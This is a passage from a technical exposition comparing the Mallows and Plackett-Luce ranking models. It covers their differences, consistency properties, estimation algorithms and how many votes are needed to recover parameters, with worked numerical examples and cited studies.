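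The main practical obstacle is computing Z. According to Vitelli and colleagues, Z has formulas for the Kendall tau, Cayley and Hamming distances, but computing it for the footrule or Spearman's rho is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for large numbers of candidates. One workaround is to count how many rankings lie at each distance from the centre. When they wrote, published counts went up to 50 candidates for the footrule but only 14 for Spearman's rho, so they approximate Z for longer lists.

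Newer papers use other distances. Feng and Tang's *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (2022) introduces a distance called the reverse major index, for data in which people choose an ordered list of favourites from different sets of candidates. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) estimates the distance from the votes.

Another extension, the generalised Mallows model, keeps the Kendall tau distance but gives each stage of the top-down method its own dispersion parameter. A single φ implies that people are equally good at choosing the next candidate at every stage, or agree equally well about it, but often they agree about their favourites and not about the rest. With m candidates there are m − 1 dispersion parameters, because the last place involves no choice. In *Mallows Ranking Models*, Tang (2019) traces the model to Michael Fligner and Joseph Verducci.

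For example, suppose the central ranking is abc, with a dispersion of 1/4 for first place and 1 for second. The first choice is a, b or c with probability 16/21, 4/21 or 1/21, and the other two candidates are equally likely to follow in either order. The rankings abc and acb each have probability 8/21, so voters mostly agree that a is best but have no common view about b and c. No single φ can produce this, because abc and acb are equally probable only when φ = 1, which makes bac equally probable too. If all the stages have the same dispersion, the generalised model reduces to the ordinary one.

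## How do the two models differ, and can one distribution be both?

Plackett-Luce with weights 4, 2 and 1 and Mallows with central ranking abc and φ = 1/2 agree on four of the six rankings. They differ only on the two that start with b:

| Ranking | Plackett-Luce | Mallows |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| acb | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| bac | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| bca | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| cab | 9.5% | 9.5% |
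| cba | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Both models can build a ranking from the top down, and here they differ only in the draw for second place after b comes first. In both, a, b and c take first place with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If a comes first, b beats c with odds of 2 to 1 in both models, and if c comes first, a beats b with the same odds. If b comes first, a still has four tickets to c's one in the Plackett-Luce lottery, so a beats c with odds of 4 to 1. In the Mallows model, removing b leaves a and c as neighbours in the central ranking, so the odds are 2 to 1.

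In both models, the probabilities of drawing a, b and c first are in the ratio 1 : φ : φ². Plackett-Luce keeps these weights for later draws, whereas Mallows reassigns the weights after each draw according to the order of the remaining candidates. The reassignment doesn't affect the odds if a or c is drawn first. If b is drawn first, the odds of a against c are 1 : φ² under Plackett-Luce but 1 : φ under Mallows.

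*Choosing to Rank* (Ragain and Ugander, 2018) describes this choice rule as "reverse-engineered" from the Mallows distribution. It is a strange account of how people choose, because a's advantage over c halves when b is removed, which violates Luce's axiom. The rule is more natural as a description of someone who reads down a list and sometimes skips an entry.

With three candidates, the two distributions are hard to tell apart. The divergence from this Mallows distribution to this Plackett-Luce distribution is about 0.014. If the votes come from the Mallows model, it typically takes about 215 of them before the data are 20 times more probable under Mallows than under Plackett-Luce with these weights.

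### Multiplying the odds

Pairwise odds are enough to show the difference. Under Plackett-Luce, odds multiply along a chain, so 2 to 1 for a over b and 2 to 1 for b over c imply 4 to 1 for a over c. In the Mallows example, the first two odds are also 2 to 1, but a comes before c with probability 16/21, which gives odds of 16 to 5, or 3.2 to 1.

Mallows odds fall short of the product for every φ between 0 and 1. The rankings abc, acb and bac put a before c and have probabilities proportional to 1, φ and φ. The other three have probabilities proportional to φ², φ² and φ³. The odds for a over c are therefore

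(1 + 2φ) / (2φ² + φ³) = (1/φ²) × (1 + 2φ)/(2 + φ).

For two candidates two places apart in the central ranking, multiplying the odds of the neighbouring pairs would give 1/φ², but the Mallows odds are lower whenever φ is below 1. With φ = 1/2, they are 0.8 times that product. The gap grows with distance in the central ranking. With ten candidates and φ = 1/2, the top candidate comes before the bottom one with odds of about 127 to 1, whereas multiplying nine odds of 2 to 1 gives 512 to 1.

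These Mallows figures are for pairs taken from longer rankings. If voters see only a and c, a Mallows model with φ = 1/2 gives odds of 2 to 1, which is further from 4 to 1. So under Mallows, unlike Plackett-Luce, the odds between a and c depend on whether b was on the list.

### Dropping candidates

Marginal consistency means that ranking only a and c gives the same distribution as ranking a, b and c and then crossing out b. In general, write P_A for the family's distribution over rankings of a set A, and let B be a smaller set taken from A. For every ranking s of B, marginal consistency requires

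P_B(s) = Σ P_A(r),

where the sum runs over all rankings r of A that put the members of B in the order s. Noothigattu and colleagues apply this definition to what they call permutation processes, which have a distribution for every finite set of candidates.

Plackett-Luce is marginally consistent, as its noisy-score version shows. That version adds independent Gumbel noise to every candidate's score and sorts the totals. Crossing out b leaves the other totals unchanged, so the remaining candidates stay in the same order. Their totals are still their own scores plus independent Gumbel noise, so the shorter ranking follows Plackett-Luce with the same weights, as *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) also notes. In the example, the rankings that put a above c (abc, acb and bac) have a total probability of 8/21 + 4/21 + 8/35 = 4/5, which matches the weights 4 and 1.

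Li and colleagues give this proof and credit David Hunter with an earlier one by direct calculation. They also point out that marginal consistency is weaker than Luce's axiom. The same proof would work with Thurstone's normal noise, which doesn't produce Plackett-Luce, so marginal consistency can be used to rule out Plackett-Luce but not to confirm it.

If we remove a candidate from a Mallows ranking, the remaining candidates may not follow a Mallows model with the same φ. For example, with φ = 1/2 and the central ranking a, b, c, removing b leaves a ahead of c with probability 16/21, or 76%, but the two-candidate model with φ = 1/2 gives 2/3. Changing φ to 5/16 for the shorter list would fix this case, since with two candidates there is only one probability to match.

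With four candidates, changing φ no longer helps. Suppose the central ranking is abcd, φ = 1/2, and we cross out b. Then a beats c with odds of 16 to 5, while c beats d with odds of 2 to 1. A Mallows model for the remaining three would have to be centred on acd, the order that majorities support, but it would then give a over c and c over d the same odds, whatever the value of φ.

Some shorter lists do keep the Mallows form. In *Lengths of Monotone Subsequences in a Mallows Permutation*, Bhatnagar and Peled (2013) prove that the order of any candidates who are consecutive in the central ranking follows a Mallows model with the same φ. This holds because repeated insertion can start from either end of the central ranking and stop early. If the central ranking is abcd, we can therefore keep abc, bcd, ab, bc or cd without changing φ.

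Bhatnagar and Peled also show that, under Mallows, the orders within two groups of candidates are independent if the central ranking places one whole group above the other. Under Plackett-Luce this is true of any two groups that share no members, because each group's order depends only on its own members' noise. Under Mallows it can fail when the groups overlap in the central ranking. For example, with central ranking abcd and φ = 1/2, a precedes c in 76.2% of rankings, and b precedes d in 76.2%. If the two orders were independent, both would occur together in 58.0% of rankings, but they do so in 58.4%.

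According to *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues, 2018), Mallows is not a random utility model, meaning a model that ranks items by sorting noisy scores. This is certainly true if the same scores must work for every list. Removing a candidate doesn't change the other scores, so any such model is marginally consistent, even with correlated noise, whereas Mallows is not. For a single fixed list, though, correlated noise can reproduce any distribution over rankings, since we could draw the ranking first and then choose scores to match it.

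### Reading the rankings backwards

People can also rank from worst to best, choosing the last-place item first, which Ragain and Ugander call repeated elimination. To build a Plackett-Luce ranking this way, we can give a, b and c elimination weights of 1, 2 and 4, which are proportional to the reciprocals of their old weights. The odds for every pair stay the same, with a beating b by 2 to 1, b beating c by 2 to 1 and a beating c by 4 to 1.

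However, the distribution over complete rankings is different. The probability of bac falls from 22.9% to 19.0%, and that of acb rises from 19.0% to 22.9%. *Learning Rank Functionals* (2014) defines a reverse Plackett-Luce model and notes that it generally differs from the ordinary one. Rankings built from the bottom up pass the multiplication test perfectly even though they don't follow Plackett-Luce, so passing the test isn't enough to identify a Plackett-Luce model.

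Building a ranking from the top and building it from the bottom give the same distribution only if all the weights are equal. Suppose a, b and c have weights A, B and C. If we build from the top, abc is (A + C)/(B + C) times as probable as bac. If we build from the bottom, c is eliminated first in both rankings, so the ratio is A/B. The two ratios are equal only when A = B, and the same argument applies to every other pair. Marginal consistency extends the result to longer lists, since we can cross out all but three candidates.

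A Mallows model remains a Mallows model when every vote is reversed, because reversing both a vote and the central ranking doesn't change the number of pairs on which they disagree. The reversed votes follow a Mallows model centred on cba with the same φ. An analyst who mistakenly treats last place as first will therefore get an equivalent Mallows fit with the central ranking reversed, but the Plackett-Luce fit will generally be a different model.

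### One peak, with different slopes

Both models have a single most probable ranking, unless Plackett-Luce weights are tied or the Mallows parameter φ is 1. Any other ranking has at least one adjacent pair of candidates in the opposite order from the most probable ranking, and swapping them makes the ranking more probable under both models. Repeating such swaps always leads to the most probable ranking, so neither model can have a second peak for an opposing camp. Fligner, Critchlow and Verducci (1992), in *Probability models on rankings*, call this property strong unimodality.

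Neither model can produce a cycle of majorities. *Label Ranking with Abstention* (2011) proves that if a prediction keeps only the pairs whose order is more certain than some threshold, those pairs never contradict each other under either model.

The slopes around the peak are different. In the Mallows model, swapping two adjacent candidates out of their central order always multiplies the probability by φ. In Plackett-Luce, the effect depends on who is ranked below them. If x is heavier than y and R is the total weight of the candidates below both, putting y ahead of x multiplies the probability by

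(weight of y + R) / (weight of x + R).

In the example, swapping a and b multiplies the probability by 3/5 when c is below them and by 1/2 when c is above them. The difference can be much greater in a long list. If 98 candidates of weight 1 are ranked below a and b, the swap lowers the probability by only 2%, but if those 98 are ranked above them, it halves the probability. Under Plackett-Luce, a wrong order near the top therefore lowers the probability less than the same wrong order at the bottom.

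The models also differ in what their parameters can express. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* uses Plackett-Luce as a "high-parameter benchmark" because it has m − 1 free weights for m candidates, while Mallows always has one central ranking and one φ. This comparison makes Mallows look slightly simpler than it is, since the central ranking for ten candidates is one of 3,628,800 possibilities.

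Plackett-Luce's extra weights allow uneven gaps between candidates, so it can describe one clear favourite followed by several near-equals. Mallows gives every neighbouring pair the same odds, and Mao and colleagues think human rankings easily violate this assumption. They also criticise Plackett-Luce for giving every candidate's noise the same variance, which means it cannot show that people disagree more about one food than another when both have the same average appeal.

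### When the models coincide

With two candidates, the models are the same. If 70% of voters prefer a, the distribution is Plackett-Luce with weights 7 and 3, and it is also Mallows with φ = 3/7. The models also coincide for any number of candidates when every ranking is equally likely. This distribution is Plackett-Luce with equal weights and Mallows with φ = 1.

With three or more candidates, no other distribution is both, and the last draw is enough to prove it. Under Mallows, whichever two candidates are left at the end, the one higher in the central ranking wins with odds of 1 to φ. Under Plackett-Luce, the odds are the ratio of their weights. If one distribution were both, and its central ranking put a above b above c, then a's weight would have to be 1/φ times b's, b's 1/φ times c's, and a's also 1/φ times c's. The first two conditions make a's weight 1/φ² times c's, so 1/φ² = 1/φ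 and φ = 1. The same proof works for the generalised Mallows model, with φ as the dispersion at the final stage, because it doesn't use the earlier stages.

The two models approach each other at the opposite extreme. *Label Ranking with Abstention* notes that the Mallows distribution puts all its probability on the central ranking as φ shrinks towards 0. Plackett-Luce approaches the same limit as each weight becomes vastly larger than the next, although positive weights always leave some probability on other rankings.

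With three candidates, a distribution over the six rankings has five free probabilities, so it is a point in a five-dimensional space. The Plackett-Luce distributions form a two-dimensional surface in that space, and the Mallows distributions form six curves, one for each central ranking. All six curves start on the surface at the uniform distribution and meet it again only in the limit where everyone votes the same way. In between, they stay close to it. Each ranking's probability under Mallows is within about 3.9 percentage points of its probability under Plackett-Luce with weights in the ratio 1 : φ : φ². A good fit to three candidates is therefore weak evidence for either model over the other.

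If a learned model's predictions converge, they approach one distribution for each kind of person and list of candidates. With three or more candidates, that distribution can be both Plackett-Luce and Mallows only if all rankings are equally likely, or in the limiting case where one ranking is certain. If votes come from a Mallows model between these extremes, a Plackett-Luce model cannot match their distribution exactly, even when fitted to unlimited data.

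## If votes really come from Plackett-Luce, does fitting recover it?

Suppose the votes are independent draws from a Plackett-Luce model with unknown weights. If the set of candidates is fixed, maximum likelihood recovers the weights, and therefore the probability of every ranking, as votes accumulate. Recovery is harder when the number of candidates also grows, because each voter then ranks only a small share of them.

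### The log-likelihood

For a single vote, write s₁ for the score of the candidate in first place, s₂ for the score of the one in second place, and so on. The logarithm of the vote's probability is

log P = Σ [s_j − log(e^(s_j) + e^(s_(j+1)) + … + e^(s_m))],

where the sum runs over the m − 1 draws, from j = 1 to m − 1. The log-likelihood is the total of these quantities over all votes.

As a running example, suppose 105 people rank a, b and c as follows:

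| abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 24 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

These are exactly the proportions that weights of 4, 2 and 1 produce, so a good method should return those weights.

The log-likelihood is concave in the scores, so it never curves upwards along a straight line and a search for the maximum can't get stuck on a lower peak. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) writes the curvature as a sum over draws. If we move the scores in some direction, each draw contributes minus the variance of the changes in the candidates' scores, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning that draw. The variance for the first draw is zero only if all the scores move by the same amount, which doesn't change the model. So if we require the scores to add up to zero, there is at most one maximum. This holds for the scores, but not in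 general for the parameters of a neural network that outputs them.

### When the best weight is infinite

The likelihood may have no maximum at finite scores. Suppose the only votes are abc and acb. Both rank a first, so raising a's weight always improves the fit. If b and c have weight 1 and a has weight w, each vote has probability ½ × w/(w + 2). This is 0.25 for w = 2 and 0.49 for w = 98, and it keeps rising towards 0.5 without reaching it.

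The likelihood reaches its maximum at finite weights only if, for every split of the candidates into two groups, some vote ranks a member of the first group above a member of the second and some vote does the opposite. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) gives this as the exact condition for pairwise data, and the reasoning also works for complete rankings. If one group always finishes above the other, raising all its weights together always improves the fit. When every split has results in both directions, pushing any group's weights towards infinity makes at least one observed vote almost impossible.

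The condition can fail by chance even when the true weights are moderate. If items a, b and c have weights 4, 2 and 1, the likelihood for five votes has no finite maximum about 14% of the time, usually because a always comes first or c always comes last. With 20 votes, this happens less than 0.01% of the time.

Regularisation keeps the estimates finite by subtracting a penalty for extreme scores from the log-likelihood. A ridge penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared scores. If we subtract half that sum in the example with two votes, a's estimated weight is about 3.2 times that of b or c. With the same penalty and 100 votes for each of the two rankings, it is about 123 times that of b or c, so the estimate still grows as evidence for a accumulates.

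In *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets*, El Housni and Ibn Brahim (2026) asked AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to act as shopping assistants and rank five products out of ten. They collected 32,400 rankings, fitted Plackett-Luce models to 27,000 of them, and tested the fit on the other 5,400. Without a ridge penalty on the log-likelihood, a product that an assistant always put first would have had an infinite weight. They prove that with the penalty, the log-likelihood always has exactly one finite maximum.

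### Hunter's algorithm

At the maximum, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero for every score. This means that the number of draws each candidate won equals the number the model expects it to win, given who was in the pool each time. For a candidate with weight w, the expected number is the sum of w/T over all the draws it took part in, where T is the total weight in the pool. Rearranging gives

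w = (draws won) / (sum of 1/T over draws taken part in).

The totals on the right depend on the weights, so we can't solve for the weights directly. David Hunter's 2004 algorithm starts with a guess, computes the right-hand side for every candidate, uses the results as the new weights and repeats.

With the 105 votes, we can start from equal weights of 1. A candidate wins a draw in every vote that doesn't put it last, so a wins 94 draws, b wins 75 and c wins 41. All three take part in the 105 first draws, where T = 3. The second draw has T = 2, and a takes part in it in the 45 votes where it isn't first. Its new weight is therefore

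94 / (105/3 + 45/2) = 94/57.5, or about 1.63.

The same calculation gives 75/72.5, or about 1.03, for b and 41/80, or about 0.51, for c. The ratio is 3.19 : 2.02 : 1 after one step, 3.74 : 2.03 : 1 after two, and 3.91 : 2.01 : 1 after three, approaching 4 : 2 : 1.

The likelihood never falls from one step to the next. At each step, the algorithm replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that equals it at the current weights and never exceeds it elsewhere. The new weights maximise this simpler function, so the log-likelihood is at least as high there as at the old weights.

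For pairs, this is the same as an algorithm that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929. Han and colleagues note that it converges from any starting point but can be slow, and they study Mark Newman's family of variants. The variant that is usually fastest works reliably only if it updates one candidate at a time. Suppose a beats b in seven comparisons out of ten. This variant sets a's weight to 7/3 times b's, and b's to 3/7 times a's. If we start from equal weights and update a first, then b, we get the correct ratio of 7 to 3 immediately. If we update both at once, the ratio alternates forever between 49 to 9 and 1 to 1.

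### More votes for the same candidates

The estimates are statistically consistent because the log-likelihood per vote, at any given scores, approaches a limit that peaks only at the true scores. That limit is the expected log-probability of a new vote, which equals a constant minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model's. The divergence is zero at the true scores and positive at all others, because different scores that sum to zero give different pairwise probabilities.

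We also need to show that the peak for the actual votes approaches this one. With enough votes, the log-likelihood is almost certainly lower everywhere on a small sphere around the true scores than at its centre. Because the log-likelihood is concave, it can't rise again further out, so its maximum must be inside the sphere. This works for a sphere of any size, so the estimates converge to the true scores.

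With n votes, the typical error in the fitted scores is of order 1/√n. At the true scores, each vote adds a random amount with mean zero to the slope of the log-likelihood, so the total slope is of order √n. The curvature grows in proportion to n. The distance from the true scores to the peak is roughly the slope divided by the curvature, which is of order 1/√n.

For example, with weights 4, 2 and 1, the standard error of the difference between the scores of a and b is about 1.93/√n. The true ratio of their weights is 2, and the estimated ratio will be between about 1.4 and 2.9 in 95% of samples of 100 votes, and between about 1.93 and 2.08 in 95% of samples of 10,000. The divergence shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, because it is roughly quadratic near its minimum. For large n it averages about (m − 1)/(2n), or 0.001 for three candidates and 1,000 votes.

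### Splitting rankings into pairs

Analysts often split rankings into pairs to use methods designed for pairwise comparisons. The vote abc then becomes three results: a over b, a over c and b over c. These results aren't independent, since the first and third together imply the second.

Han and Xu prove that we can treat the pairs as independent and still recover the right scores. This works because Plackett-Luce is marginally consistent, so each pair follows the Bradley-Terry model with the original weights. The fitted scores make each candidate's predicted average position match its actual average position in the votes. When everyone ranks every candidate, two sets of votes with the same average positions therefore give the same estimates. The dependence between pairs does affect the standard errors, so Han and Xu derive a formula that accounts for it.

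Hajek and colleagues also consider splitting each ranking into pairs that share no candidates, chosen without looking at the candidates' positions. A vote on a, b, c and d might be split into a against c and b against d. The outcomes of these two comparisons are independent under Plackett-Luce, but the method uses only two of the six possible pairs.

Another tempting shortcut is to use only candidates in neighbouring positions, which gives nine pairs for a ranking of ten candidates instead of 45. Azari Soufiani (2014), in *Revisiting Random Utility Models*, shows that this is inconsistent for Plackett-Luce. The 105 votes illustrate the problem:

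| Pair | True ratio of weights | Results from all pairs | Results from adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 2 : 1 | 70 : 35 | 50 : 29 |
| b against c | 2 : 1 | 70 : 35 | 46 : 25 |
| a against c | 4 : 1 | 84 : 21 | 44 : 16 |

The votes in which a and b aren't adjacent are acb and bca, which favour a by 20 to 6. Leaving them out removes some of the strongest evidence for a. Fitting Bradley-Terry to the adjacent pairs by maximum likelihood gives weights of about 2.92 : 1.76 : 1, and more votes in the same proportions wouldn't change that. These weights put the candidates in the right order but give the wrong distribution.

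Choosing pairs by position can still give the correct ratio. If we compare only the first-place candidate with everyone below it, a beats b by 60 to 30, as it should. The winner of a draw beats everyone else in the pool, and the odds between any two possible winners are the ratio of their weights. Adjacent pairs leave out the winner's comparisons with candidates further down, so whether two candidates form a pair depends on where the others finish.

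Splitting rankings into pairwise comparisons can save a lot of computing time. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013) solve linear equations for the weights instead of maximizing the likelihood. The equations are based on how often each candidate beats each of the others. They report that their algorithms are significantly faster than Hunter's.

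### When the number of candidates grows

So far, the number of votes has grown while the number of candidates has stayed fixed. In many large datasets, each person sees only a small share of the candidates. Hajek and colleagues cite the Netflix challenge, in which 480,189 users rated an average of 209 films out of 17,770.

Suppose n voters each rank k of the m candidates, so that a candidate appears in nk/m votes on average. Hajek and colleagues assume that all true scores lie within a fixed range and prove that no method can guarantee an average squared error per candidate below the order of m/(nk), the reciprocal of that average. If each voter receives a random selection of candidates, maximum likelihood achieves this rate to within a factor of log m. The total number of ranked places, nk, must therefore grow faster than m for the average error to vanish, and growing faster than m log m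 is enough. Splitting each ranking into pairs, either all pairs or only pairs with no candidate in common, also achieves the rate to within a factor of log m.

Random selection works well because it connects the candidates in a comparison graph, where each candidate is a point and a line joins two candidates if somebody ranked both. If the graph falls into two separate parts, the scores in one part can't be compared with those in the other, however many votes there are. If only a few lines connect the parts, their relative scores are hard to estimate.

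Longer rankings are also more informative. In simulations with 1,024 candidates, Hajek and colleagues cut complete rankings into shorter ones without changing the total number of places. Cutting them into pairs increased the mean squared error roughly fourfold when all the scores were equal, and sixfold when the scores ranged from −2 to 2.

The average error can be small even when a few estimates are very bad. Han and Xu show that, under suitable conditions, the largest error among all the candidates also tends to zero, which is called uniform consistency. They assume that the true scores stay within a fixed range and that no comparison involves more than a fixed number of candidates, so their results don't cover elections in which everyone ranks an ever longer list.

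In their first model of the comparison graph, every possible set of candidates has its own probability of being compared. Let L and H be the orders of the smallest and largest expected number of comparisons per candidate. The largest error is at most of order

√(H² (log m)³ / L³),

and uniform consistency follows if this tends to zero. If every candidate takes part in about the same number of comparisons, that number only has to grow faster than (log m)³. In the second model, the candidates belong to a fixed number of groups, and comparisons within some groups may be far more common than others. The (log m)³ condition then applies only to the rarest kind of comparison, however common the rest are. The proof follows a chain from the most overestimated candidate to the most underestimated one, and the error along the chain stays small if enough comparisons connect each step to the next.

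Han and Xu also prove asymptotic normality, meaning that a candidate's error divided by its standard error approaches a standard normal distribution. This justifies the usual 95% confidence intervals, but the conditions are stricter. Even when all candidates take part in similar numbers of comparisons, those numbers must grow faster than (log m)⁸, which is about 5 million for 1,000 candidates.

In practice, far less data can be enough. One simulation has 1,000 candidates and about 39,800 comparisons of three to six candidates each. The confidence intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time for all four methods that Han and Xu tried:

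| Data used | Average standard error | Time to compute standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Complete order of each comparison | 0.105 | 284 seconds |
| All pairs | 0.112 | 5.5 seconds |
| First two places | 0.135 | 11 seconds |
| First place only | 0.187 | 3.8 seconds |

Using all pairs loses little accuracy here. In separate simulations with 200 to 1,000 candidates, the largest error fell as the number of candidates and comparisons grew. Using the complete orders gave the smallest error on average, but using all pairs did better in about one run in five.

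More data can make the confidence intervals less reliable if the added comparisons are concentrated on a few candidates. In another simulation, Han and Xu added comparisons among only 30 of 300 candidates. The intervals for those 30 became narrower but contained the true score much less than 95% of the time. The estimates for the 30 still depended on those for the other 270, which had not improved at the same rate.

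Han and Xu then fitted the model to 6,328 Hong Kong races between 1999 and 2005, involving 2,814 horses. They removed horses with fewer than ten races and those that had won or lost every race. They used all pairs of horses in each race because, with complete orders, calculating their standard errors for a 14-runner race would have required averaging over all 14! possible results, about 87 billion. The top horse had an average place of 1.81 in 21 races and a score of 5.66, with a 95% interval from 4.81 to 6.50. The second had a better average place, 1.36, but in only 11 races. Its interval ran from 3.32 to 7.52, so its weight at the upper end was about 67 times its weight at the lower end. Nobody knows the horses' true scores, so these results can't show whether the method recovered them.

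### Choosing comparisons as the results come in

The results so far assume that the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on earlier outcomes. In comparative judgement, a method of marking schoolwork, teachers pick the better of two essays, and software may use their previous answers to choose the next pair. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) proves that recovery is still possible in this setting.

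A Bayesian approach starts with a probability distribution over the scores and updates it after each comparison. Here the starting distribution is normal, so it discourages extreme scores in the same way as a ridge penalty. If the number of essays is fixed and every pair keeps receiving a positive share of the comparisons, the updated distribution concentrates around the true scores. If no two scores are equal, the probability it assigns to the correct order approaches one. If the average information per comparison also converges, the width of the updated distribution shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

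The proof works even though the software can choose each pair using everything that has happened so far, because the teacher's answer to a given pair still follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities. At the true scores, each comparison therefore still adds zero to the slope on average.

A selection rule that eventually stops choosing some pairs doesn't meet the condition. Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest choosing a pair at random some fixed fraction of the time, which ensures that every pair keeps coming up. They don't prove that their own selection rules meet the condition without this random choice. Their simulations don't test the theorem directly, since they generate the answers with Thurstone's normal noise instead of the Bradley-Terry model.

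## If votes really come from Mallows, does fitting recover it?

If every vote is an independent draw from the same Mallows model, maximum likelihood recovers the central ranking and the dispersion φ as votes accumulate. There are finitely many possible rankings, so with enough votes the fitted central ranking is almost certainly exactly right. The dispersion can take any value between 0 and 1, so its estimate gets closer to the true value but may never match it exactly.

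### The most likely centre

A vote at distance d from the centre has probability φ^d/Z, so a set of n votes has probability

φ^D / Z^n,

where D is the total Kendall tau distance from the centre to all the votes. Z is the same for every centre, and φ is below 1, so the votes are most probable when D is as small as possible. The most likely centre is therefore the Kemeny ranking, which has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the votes. We can find it without knowing φ.

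Suppose ten people rank a, b and c:

| Ranking | Votes | Total distance if this is the centre |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 4 | 10 |
| acb | 0 | 18 |
| bac | 3 | 8 |
| bca | 2 | 12 |
| cab | 0 | 22 |
| cba | 1 | 20 |

We only need to count pairs to find the distances. Six voters prefer b to a, nine prefer b to c, and seven prefer a to c. The ranking bac disagrees with four voters about a and b, one about b and c, and three about a and c, for a total distance of 8. No other ranking has a smaller total, so bac is the most likely centre, even though abc is the most common vote. Meilă, Phadnis and colleagues (2012), in *Consensus ranking under the exponential model*, show that these pairwise counts contain all the information the votes carry about the parameters, even in the generalised Mallows model.

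### Matching the average distance

Once we have the centre, the logarithm of the votes' probability is D log φ − n log Z. Its slope is zero when the average distance of the votes from the centre, D/n, equals the average distance that the model predicts. For three candidates this condition is

D/n = φ/(1 + φ) + (φ + 2φ²)/(1 + φ + φ²).

The two terms are the average numbers of reversed pairs that the second and third candidates add in the repeated insertion method. The right-hand side rises steadily from 0 at φ = 0 to 1.5 at φ = 1, so only one value of φ can match D/n. In the example, D/n is 0.8, so φ ≈ 0.43. With more candidates the equation has more terms, but a computer can still solve it easily.

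*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies the two steps to 15,000 rankings of five language models. It finds the centre by searching all 120 possible rankings, then finds φ with a one-dimensional search. The centre was the same in all 1,000 refits to randomly resampled votes, so more votes of the same kind would be very unlikely to change it. However, a stable centre doesn't show that the votes follow a Mallows model.

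Maximum likelihood gives one centre without showing how close the alternatives are. The Bayesian method of Vitelli and colleagues gives every possible centre a probability, and can also calculate quantities such as the probability that a candidate is in the true top five. It treats the dispersion as unknown too. If for simplicity we fix φ at 0.43 in the example and consider all six centres equally likely before seeing the votes, bac has a probability of 82%, abc 15% and bca 3%.

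### An exact centre and an approximate φ

Under a Mallows model, a random voter ranks any two candidates in the same order as the central ranking with probability at least 1/(1 + φ), which is more than one half. With enough votes, the majority preference on every pair will therefore almost certainly match the central ranking. The central ranking is then the only Kemeny ranking, because any other ranking contradicts the majority on at least one pair and so has more total disagreements with the votes.

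With φ = 1/2, the chance that the vote on two neighbouring candidates is tied or goes the wrong way is about 9% with 20 votes, 0.04% with 100, and one in a million with 200. Tang proves that the chance of getting the whole centre wrong shrinks at the same exponential rate. Write r for 2√φ/(1 + φ) and H for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. The chance of a wrong centre is at most

(m − H) × m! × rⁿ,

and for large n it is at least about √(2/(πn)) × rⁿ/(1 − φ). Since r is about 0.943 when φ = 1/2, each extra vote cuts the upper bound by about 6%. When φ = 0.9, r is about 0.9986, and each vote cuts it by only 0.14%.

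The estimate of φ improves more slowly. It depends on the average distance of n votes, so its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With three candidates and φ = 1/2, the standard error is about 0.058 for 100 votes and 0.0058 for 10,000. Longer rankings help because each contains more pairs. With ten candidates, the standard error for 100 votes is about 0.015.

*Optimal Learning for Mallows Block Model* (Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a guarantee for a finite number of votes. With m candidates and φ not too close to 1, on the order of log m votes are enough to find the centre, and on the order of 1/(mε²) more are enough to estimate φ to within ε. If we already know the centre and there are many candidates, one vote can be enough to estimate φ. For 100 candidates and φ = 1/2, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.036.

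The fitted distribution also converges to the true one. Once the fitted centre is correct, φ is the only parameter left to estimate, so for large n the divergence between them averages about 1/(2n), regardless of the number of candidates. For Plackett-Luce it averages about (m − 1)/(2n), which is nine times as large when there are ten candidates.

### Why the votes look too similar

Tang also proves that the fitted value of −log φ is too high on average for any number of votes. A higher −log φ means a lower φ, so the fitted model tends to overestimate how much the voters agree.

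Part of the bias comes from using the same votes to choose the centre and to measure the distance from it. The fitted centre is the ranking closest to the votes, so it is at least as close to them as the true centre. Suppose the ten votes in the example came from a model centred on abc. Their average distance from abc is 1.0, which would give φ ≈ 0.57, but the votes happen to be closer to bac, so fitting gives 0.43. With a single vote, the fitted centre is the vote itself and the fitted φ is zero, whatever the true value.

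Some bias would remain even if we knew the centre. The estimate of −log φ is a curved function of the average distance, so an average distance that is slightly too low raises the estimate more than an equal error in the other direction lowers it. Strictly speaking, the estimate's average over all possible samples is infinite, because every vote could be identical, which makes the fitted φ zero. In ordinary samples, both effects fade as votes accumulate, and the bias becomes much smaller than the random error.

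### How many votes different rules need

An analyst who only wants the centre can use any voting rule that returns a ranking. Caragiannis and colleagues ask how many votes each rule needs to find the true centre with probability at least 1 − ε. They define a family of rules, called pairwise-majority consistent, that return a ranking whenever it matches the majority preference on every pair of candidates. The family includes the Kemeny rule and Copeland's method, which sorts candidates by how many others they beat in pairwise majority votes.

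All these rules succeed with on the order of log(m/ε) votes. The proof shows that, for every pair, the expected margin in favor of the true order is at least (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) of the votes, however many candidates there are. The chance that the majority is wrong about a given pair therefore falls exponentially with the number of votes. There are only m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so a modest number of extra votes is enough to offset a large increase in candidates.

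Each majority is wrong or tied with probability at most rⁿ. So with φ = 1/2, 116 votes are enough for a 95% chance of getting every majority right among ten candidates, 196 among 100, and 274 among 1,000. Noisier votes raise the number much more than extra candidates do. With φ = 0.9 and ten candidates, the same calculation gives about 4,900.

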